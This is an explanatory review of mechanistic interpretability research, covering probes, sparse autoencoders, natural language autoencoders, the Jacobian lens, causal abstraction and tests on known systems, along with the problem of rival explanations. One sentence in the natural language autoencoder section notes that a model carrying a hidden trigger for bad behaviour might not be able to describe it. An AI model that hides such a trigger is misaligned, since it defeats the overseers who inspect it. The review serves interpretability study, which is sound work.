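To identify a component's role, they recommend stating what operation it is supposed to perform and working out what else should be true if it does. An account should predict where and when an effect will appear, which quantities will change and which will stay nearly the same. Singh and colleagues' comparison of diagonals and rows is a good example, because a neuron that only supported the network's calculations in general would have mattered equally in both.

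Anthropic researchers tested a prediction of this kind on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They had found activations linked to possible rhyme words before the model began the second line of a couplet. If these activations serve as a plan, changing them should also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the activations for one rhyme word or added those for another, the model wrote a line that built up to a different ending. This is better evidence of planning than a change in the last word alone would be.

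### Hu and colleagues' five principles

Hu and colleagues first warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, as the black-and-white probes for Othello-GPT illustrate. They then set out five principles for moving from experiments to claims about mechanisms. The principles are useful mainly because each identifies something that a successful experiment may leave unproved.

| Principle | Evidence from Othello networks | What remains open |
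|---|---|---|
| Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis | Directions and single neurons each explain part of the behaviour | Which unit, if either, is the right one |
| Distinguish information that is present from information that is used | Edits to the board change the predicted moves | Whether the network uses the board for other tasks |
| Distinguish causal relevance from causal role | Ablating neurons for a pattern mostly affects moves that depend on it | What the other neurons in layer 5 do |
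| Distinguish roles from their organisation | Early layers build the board, and layers 5 and 6 use it to find legal moves | How this route and the late-game shortcut fit together |
| Look for what stays the same across conditions | Probes find the board in other models too | Whether those models compute it in the same way |

The principle about the unit of explanation comes from experience in neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to it, so a study of only the selective neurons would have missed part of how the brain stores that information. But some networks have single units with clear meanings, and manipulating them changes behaviour, so researchers need evidence in each case.

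As evidence about organisation, Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons in both halves of the brain were active during the wait, and their activity predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, it soon recovered this pattern of activity. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown this, and researchers may need to use similar combinations of ablations to study artificial networks that self-repair.

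The last principle concerns what stays the same when the model or its training changes. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's general method stayed fairly constant across training and model size, even though different components carried it out. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They found that the models learned similar features of the board, which they consider much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier studies provided. The result is stronger evidence that learning Othello moves tends to produce information about the board, but researchers would need to edit that information in each of the seven models to show that they all use it.

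The principles help less in determining what a representation means. Under the rules, the player about to move can capture only the opponent's discs, and only the player's own discs can close a line. "Yours" and "mine" could therefore also mean "can be captured under the rules" and "can close a line under the rules". The two descriptions agree on every board, so editing the board could not distinguish them.

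## Searches that do not start from human labels

Probes can find only what someone has thought to label, and this also limits the Othello-GPT edits that relied on them. With other methods, researchers first look for structure in the activations and then try to work out what it represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The most widely used of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. A feature here is a vehicle: one unit of the autoencoder, with its own direction in the model's activation space. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, use a standard design:

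f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of activations, f says how active each feature is, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and α sets its strength.

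Suppose a layer has two activations and its state is (3, 4). The autoencoder has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and α is 0.1.

| Combination | Result | Reconstruction error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × A + 4 × B | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 × C | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 |

Both combinations rebuild the state perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the one that uses a single feature. Some researchers drop the penalty and instead keep only the k most active features, setting the rest to zero.

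Neither version needs a human category, but both assume that a few features are enough to describe any one state. The result depends on that assumption, and Hu and colleagues note that the activations could be divided up in other ways.

### How features get their names

A trained autoencoder produces numbered features without names. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of such tools still needs interpreting. To interpret a feature, a person or a language model usually looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common.

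Menon and colleagues inspected features by hand, comparing inputs that did and did not activate them. They scored each label by the correlation between the feature's activity and the activity predicted from the label, where 1 is a perfect match. The ten labels they list scored between 0.814 and 0.999, and "adverbs" scored highest.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this kind of work in 2023. In their method, a language model writes a label for a unit from examples, a model then uses the label to predict how active the unit will be on other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the unit's actual activity. Menon and colleagues avoided automated labelling because a language model might lack information about the artificial languages they were studying. The same worry applies more widely, since an automated labeller can suggest only what it can put into words.

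Labelling therefore reintroduces human categories. Menon and colleagues had written the rules of their languages, so they knew which variables to expect and looked for features that matched them. A feature that matches no expected variable is harder to interpret. A low score could mean that the feature responds to a mixture of things, that it responds to something the labeller has no description for, or that the labeller guessed badly.

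Some features never activate, so they have no examples to label. Cunningham and colleagues found in 2023 that such features begin to appear when an autoencoder has about four times as many features as the layer has activations. Other features are easy to name, but people are unlikely to think of them in advance. For example, Bricken and colleagues found separate features for the word "the" in physics and in mathematics.

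The share of features that can't be labelled well depends on what counts as a good label. Of Menon and colleagues' ten labels, nine pass a threshold of 0.9 but only five pass 0.95. Four of the features they list come from an English autoencoder with 1,024 features. They were looking for particular variables rather than trying to label every feature, so four in 1,024 isn't a success rate.

Labels also leave out whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Menon and colleagues measured this loss by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking whether the model still produced valid strings. With their original activations, all the models produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

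| Language | Valid strings with a sparsity penalty | Valid strings with the top k features |
|---|---|---|
| Matched brackets | 0.01% | 49.27% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 33.31% | 99.88% |
| Simple English sentences | 0.29% | 92.46% |

These figures are averages over autoencoders of different sizes and degrees of sparsity. The average for English with the top k features ranged from 0.37% to 92.46%, depending on how Menon and colleagues normalised the numbers. They labelled features only in the autoencoders that reconstructed well. A researcher could label every feature of a poor autoencoder accurately and still describe very little of the model.

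### Well-labelled features with no visible effect

A good label predicts when a feature is active but does not show that the model uses the feature. Menon and colleagues tested this on small two-layer transformers with 128 activations per token.

Their arithmetic language puts each operator before the one, two or three expressions it applies to. A program could check such a string by counting the expressions still missing. The count starts at 1. An operator that takes n expressions adds n − 1, and a digit subtracts 1. For the string "binary operator, 3, unary operator, 5", the count goes 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, so the string is complete.

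One feature was active almost exactly when a single expression was missing, with a correlation of 0.972. If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, forcing it to a high value should make the model write one more expression and then stop, however many were missing. Menon and colleagues set the feature to its highest value, to zero and to the negative of its highest value on unfinished strings that needed four, one, two and eight more expressions. The model wrote the required number every time.

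They got a similar result in English. In their simplified grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective, so strengthening the adjective feature should have made nouns more likely. They tried 11 settings and saw essentially no change in the mix of words or in how many sentences were grammatical.

Menon and colleagues conclude that these features are only correlated with the properties they are named after. That seems right, but the model must still track missing expressions somehow, because it completes its strings reliably. Other features may carry the same information, in which case changing just one would have little effect.

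They then added a third term to the loss to try to make the autoencoder find features that affect the output. The new term blends the feature activity of two tokens where it is similar. It penalises the autoencoder unless the model's output for the blend is the same blend of the two original outputs.

In English, this produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected, though the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix of words shifted. It produced no working features for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, or for anything in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues explain that the new term favours features with a simple, nearly linear effect on the output. An adjective has the same effect wherever it occurs, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. So even without labels, the choice of loss affects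 which features researchers find.

Menon and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models, but some features of large models clearly affect behaviour. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues identified in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers.

### Circles of weekdays and months

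Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a single direction, but some structures span more than one direction. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such structures in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They found rings of activations for the days of the week and the months of the year. They identified the rings by their geometry, then labeled them based on which words lay where.

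A ring suits weekdays because they repeat. If Monday is at 0° and the days are evenly spaced, each day is 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°, after the one before. Adding three days then means turning by about 154.3°. Saturday is at 257.1°, so three days later is 411.4°, which is the same as 51.4°, or Tuesday. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. No single direction across the ring can represent this cycle either. The direction that runs through Monday, for example, gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value.

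Engels and colleagues also found that the models use these rings. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the geometry takes part in this kind of calculation, called modular arithmetic. This use is better evidence of representation than the shape alone.

The rings show that researchers can find a structure before they have a name for it. But they could name this one immediately because they already knew the order of the days. If a model arranged words in an equally regular ring whose order meant nothing to people, the plot would look like a jumble of unrelated words, and researchers might well overlook it.

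### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Earlier researchers had found human chess concepts in the network. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that humans lack.

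They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with a task, without irrelevant detail. A concept doesn't need a name under this definition. If someone does better at the task after learning a concept, it contains knowledge, whether or not anyone can say what it is.

Their method has four steps:

1. Find a direction v in one layer of the network by making ‖v‖₁ as small as possible while meeting certain constraints. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights in v, so this step favours directions that use few activations. The constraints require the direction to separate examples of the concept from other examples. For concepts that involve a plan, the examples are sequences of moves, including some from AlphaZero's search.
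2. Keep only directions that contain something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. Keep only directions that help another AI system, which does not yet know the concept, with a related task.
4. Choose chess positions that illustrate each remaining concept and give them to expert players as puzzles.

The second step compares the network's activations for the two sets of games. Suppose a layer has three activations, and the third is always zero in human games but varies in AlphaZero's. A concept with the direction (0, 0, 1) would pass, while one with the direction (1, 0, 0) would not. Board positions varied more in the human games than in AlphaZero's, so concepts did not pass simply because AlphaZero's games had more varied positions.

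Schut and colleagues give an example in which most players would continue their attack on the kingside by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. In its search, this was the only plan that kept its advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, worked on the puzzles and then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing its solutions than before. Their comments also suggested they understood and appreciated its plans. They learned from examples, without anyone having to define the concepts in words.

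This is good evidence that a network can contain useful knowledge that experts lack but can learn. It is weaker evidence that each player learned the particular concept behind a puzzle. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they improved by learning the concepts, by practicing, or by getting a better general sense of AlphaZero's style. A player might also find the right move without using the concept.

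AlphaZero's concepts may not be very alien. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. Any chess player can follow "bring the queen back and regroup on the other side", although few would think of it in that position. The researchers suggest that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own. If so, the grandmasters mostly lacked knowledge of when to apply ideas they already had.

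The study also does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the third step removed any concept that the researchers could not teach to another AI system. They chose exceptionally strong players, hoping that these players could just manage to learn the new concepts. Concepts that passed neither test could be useless, poorly extracted or too difficult, and the study cannot show whether any of them are impossible for people to learn.

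### Natural language autoencoders

Two methods from 2026 translate activations into words without starting from a chosen category. In the first, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

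‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt activation. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a passage of text in place of a list of active features.

After training, the text was enough to recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The method can suggest hypotheses that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the verbaliser's texts repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, long before the answer began. The researchers then looked for faulty training data and found foreign questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. In Peirce's terms, they drew a hypothesis from the texts and tested it against the training data.

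In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the rhyming couplet that other Anthropic researchers had used to study planning. The verbaliser's text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. So the texts are related to what drives the model's output, but only loosely.

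The training loss doesn't reward a text for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the texts readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also added a penalty to keep the verbaliser close to this starting point. In early runs without the summaries, the verbaliser sometimes drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Human language is therefore a constraint the researchers imposed, and activations can be easier to rebuild from text that people can't read.

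To check for a hidden code in the readable texts, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning. But the texts often include false details. The text for a passage about Korean historical records, for example, included a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

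These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about a passage with the passage, but a claim about what the model believes can't be checked this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation does not contain.

The method leaves the remaining 20–40% of the variance untranslated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. They do not know how common this is. The texts also describe only what an activation contains at one point, so they would not show that weekdays form a ring or how the model rotates the ring.

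### The Jacobian lens

The second method identifies which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call it the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes relative to a small change in each input. If increasing an activation by 0.01 increases a final activation by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3.

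Gurnee and colleagues calculate this table for the step from a layer ℓ to the model's final layer, and average it over 1,000 texts and over all later positions in each text:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at layer ℓ)

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here h is an activation at layer ℓ, norm rescales the result, W is the table the model uses to score every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. The averaging helps identify words that an activation tends to promote in general, since it might lead to a certain word in one text for reasons specific to that text.

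In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word in several layers was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model was writing only about the painting.

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Some result of this kind was likely, since the lens is built from effects on the model's words. For a more informative comparison, they located concepts in a different way, using the model's activations when someone asks about them. They split each concept's activation into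 a part that a few lens directions could account for and a remainder, then tried the swap with each part at equal strength.

| What they swapped | New answer among the model's top five |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept that lens directions account for | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

The part that worked made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the median case. This is also a reason for caution about natural language autoencoders, since a text that recovers 80% of the variance could still miss something small that strongly affects what the model does.

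The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so in its basic form it has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name. Its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, either because those layers contain no reportable content or because the lens cannot detect it. In the layers where the lens works, the part of an activation that it can express in a few words accounts for at most 10% of the variance. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features align with that part, and the rest mostly track grammar and other low-level details.

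When prevented from using the states that the lens translates, the model classified text and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but did much worse on tasks that required several steps of reasoning. According to Anthropic, these states are not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

States that the lens does not translate may still be easy for people to describe. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it correctly supplied "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared among the top words at three points in the same passage. The model used this grammatical distinction, which people named centuries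 ago, in both cases.

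## Tests on known systems and the problem of rival explanations

Researchers can seldom check whether a method has led them to the right explanation of a trained network, because nobody knows in advance how the network works. They can instead test the method on a system people already understand. If it leads to a false or empty conclusion there, they have less reason to trust similar conclusions about a language model.

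### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. This let Jonas and Kording simulate every transistor while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

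Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead to a description like this.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but they are not specialised for that game. Each belongs to a simple device such as an adder, and a game may need it only because of the sums the chip happens to do while starting that game. A neuroscientist who found a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong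 might have mistakenly reported a "Donkey Kong transistor".

They also measured how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. Neuroscientists use similar comparisons to work out what a neuron responds to. For a few transistors, the two were strongly related. Jonas and Kording show five of these, and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They think the relation probably came from differences between stages of the game. A probe for brightness could have succeeded for the same reason.

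Other analyses gave a mixture of true, false and unhelpful results:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Average the activity in small regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator (which holds results), but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The first claim is right and the second is wrong |
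| Reduce all the activity to six patterns over time | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The last method is the closest to a search for features without labels. Its results were correct, and neuroscientists often take this kind of match as a sign that the variable matters to the brain. On the chip, however, the match did not explain how the computation works.

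The study fairly tests these methods only as people often use them, without a specific hypothesis. Jonas and Kording say removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. They also think someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to part of the chip might find an adder.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying complex AI systems the way life scientists study organisms. One of their examples is CLIP, an image model that could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook's recommendation is compatible with the microprocessor results because they want researchers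 to coordinate several methods, including systematic manipulation, and do not expect much from any method used alone.

### Networks with known contents

A microprocessor is very different from a neural network, so researchers also build networks around known algorithms. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of transformers trained so that chosen components carry out specific steps of a known algorithm. Researchers can then count how many of the true components a method finds and how many irrelevant ones it includes. Failure on such a network is a serious reason to doubt the method, but success is less conclusive because ordinary training may produce a much messier arrangement.

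Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They chose 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up eight of them. Twenty of the directions lay in one plane, and the other 80 had no special structure. They then trained several autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature for one of the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of turning up again in another autoencoder. So the method can fail to find the true directions even when its assumption that activations are sums of a few directions is correct.

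### Readable features in random networks

A transformer with random weights is another kind of known system, because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. If well-labelled features indicated learned concepts, the random copies should have had few of them.

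Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and asked a language model to write a label for each feature. They then gave the model the label and some text with certain tokens marked, and asked whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks mostly overlapped. The difference was clearer in the smallest model. Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that label scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

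To check that the scores were not meaningless, Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with a new random list of numbers as the input for each occurrence of a token, so the same word never had the same input twice. The label scores fell to nearly chance. This suggests that random networks scored highly because they still turn each word into a consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word, and a language model can label it accurately.

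The labels may therefore be true and still provide almost no evidence about learning. Suppose that 80% of features from trained networks and 75% of features from random ones get good labels (invented figures). A good label then multiplies the odds that a feature came from a trained network by only 80 ÷ 75, or about 1.07.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that did not show up in the label scores. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas features in the random models mostly still responded to one token or a few. A researcher who reports a feature for sarcasm, say, should therefore check whether a random network has one that scores just as high.

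### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Random networks help researchers find explanations that are too easy to obtain. A separate problem is that several explanations may pass every test on a network that has learned its task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list nearly all the possible explanations.

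One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
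|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same answer, so we cannot tell them apart from behaviour, much as Anderson argued about pictures and lists. But their intermediate steps differ, so one might expect the network's activations to show which algorithm it uses.

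More than one explanation often fits a known system, because a researcher has to decide which activations count as "yes". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The description "A or B" fits the neuron perfectly if anything above 0.5 counts as "yes", and "A and B" fits it perfectly if the threshold is 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and then for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159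 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. These medians exclude networks for which the searches found no explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. No network had exactly one explanation of the first kind.

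These counts somewhat exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network could contain two copies of a computation, and then both explanations would be true. They would conflict only if each were meant to be complete. Many of the interpretations do assign different computations to the same neuron, however, and passing the usual tests gives no reason to prefer one of them.

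It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers. Language models do far more than distinguish two digits, so their behaviour may rule out more explanations, but they also have vastly more parts that could be combined into an explanation.

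### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

Researchers who start from a candidate algorithm often rely on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Roughly, changing a step of the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

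The sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. If the result of that check is changed to "first", the algorithm will answer "Kristi". To test whether a language model works this way, researchers run it on another sentence in which the first person named is the giver, and patch the activations that supposedly store the result of the check into the run on the original sentence. If the model now answers "Kristi" too, the algorithm passes that test. Its score is the share of such tests in which the model and the algorithm agree.

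The part that stores the result need not be a particular neuron, so researchers train an alignment map. The map translates the activations into new coordinates, researchers replace the values of some of these, and the map translates the coordinates back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to choosing directions in activation space, but causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

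Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, a suitable map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
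- The steps of the algorithm can be fitted into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because every input leaves a distinct state, a complicated map can in effect look up which input produced a given state. It can then translate the altered coordinates into whatever state makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The resulting agreement comes from a look-up table in the researcher's tool, so it would not show that the network carries out the algorithm's steps.

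The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for transformers with random weights, if the numbers in them have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly all outputs in practice. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so it remained possible that nobody could find one.

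Sutter and colleagues found such maps for the task with the two names. Of the Pythia models they used, only the larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map made the algorithm match models of every size, and the score reached 100% on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complicated map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Linear maps scored that well only on the fully trained model.

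Some algorithms were harder to match. In another task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were of the same type (equal inputs in both pairs, or unequal inputs in both). One candidate algorithm began by copying the first input, and its score stayed around 50% even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their map, since the network seems to contain the necessary information.

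For the other algorithms, scores with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished the relevant steps by then. But scores were almost perfect in every layer when the maps were nonlinear. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about where a step takes place just by changing the map.

### Features that change from one run to the next

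The choice of tool also affects which features sparse autoencoders find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that these features are neither a complete list nor the basic units of a network's representations, although some researchers had hoped they would be both. By transferring features between autoencoders, they showed that the lists were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that many features split into combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder. To take an invented example, a feature for Irish rivers might combine one for Ireland and one for rivers. They suggest that researchers either look for basic units by other methods or choose the autoencoder size that suits their purpose.

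Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% had a match in 5% or fewer.

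An unstable feature may still reflect real structure. Suppose one autoencoder finds three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest similarity between a feature in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so none of them match. But both sets are axes for the same three-dimensional space.

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found a pattern like the one seen with the 20 artificial directions that shared a plane. The unstable features of one autoencoder rarely appeared in another, but the subspace of activation space that their directions span largely did. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

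Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features from an autoencoder and put its output back into GPT-2. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

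When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the labels could still score highly. Stability is therefore better evidence than a high label score that a feature reflects something the model learned, though it does not show that the label is right. All 96 autoencoders also used the same data and the same assumption that a few features are enough to describe each activation, so they could all share the same errors. Stability also depends on the method. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

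### What researchers can do about rival explanations

Some researchers do not think they need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. If an explanation allows engineers to predict and control a network, it may not matter that another would do so equally well. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues responded similarly in 2024 to the worry about dormant routes, arguing that explanations found with alignment maps are still useful for prediction and manipulation. This defence is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it does not support the claim that the model represents each city's position rather than its country, because that claim is about which of the rival explanations is true.

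To choose between rivals, researchers can restrict the hypotheses before they see the results. Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. This helps because linear maps' scores roughly tracked the model's performance on the task, whereas complicated maps succeeded before the model had learned anything. But Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify taking this as support for linear representation. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. A researcher who considers only linear maps will also miss anything the network stores nonlinearly, which is a version of the bad-lot objection.

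Another restriction is to prefer simple explanations, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their experiments, choosing by simplicity still left more than one explanation, and they see little reason to reject a completely different account of a network just because it needs one more neuron.

Testing new predictions is more persuasive, since the results can count against a hypothesis that fits all the existing ones. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with some names, and it scored low on sentences with others. The map had apparently learned about particular names instead of a step that the model performs for any name. Many of the circuits in the XOR network might fail a new test too. A circuit that leaves out a neuron shows that the remaining neurons can compute XOR, but not that the full network computes it without that neuron. Researchers can test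 this by removing the neuron from the full network, which should make no difference if the circuit is the whole explanation.

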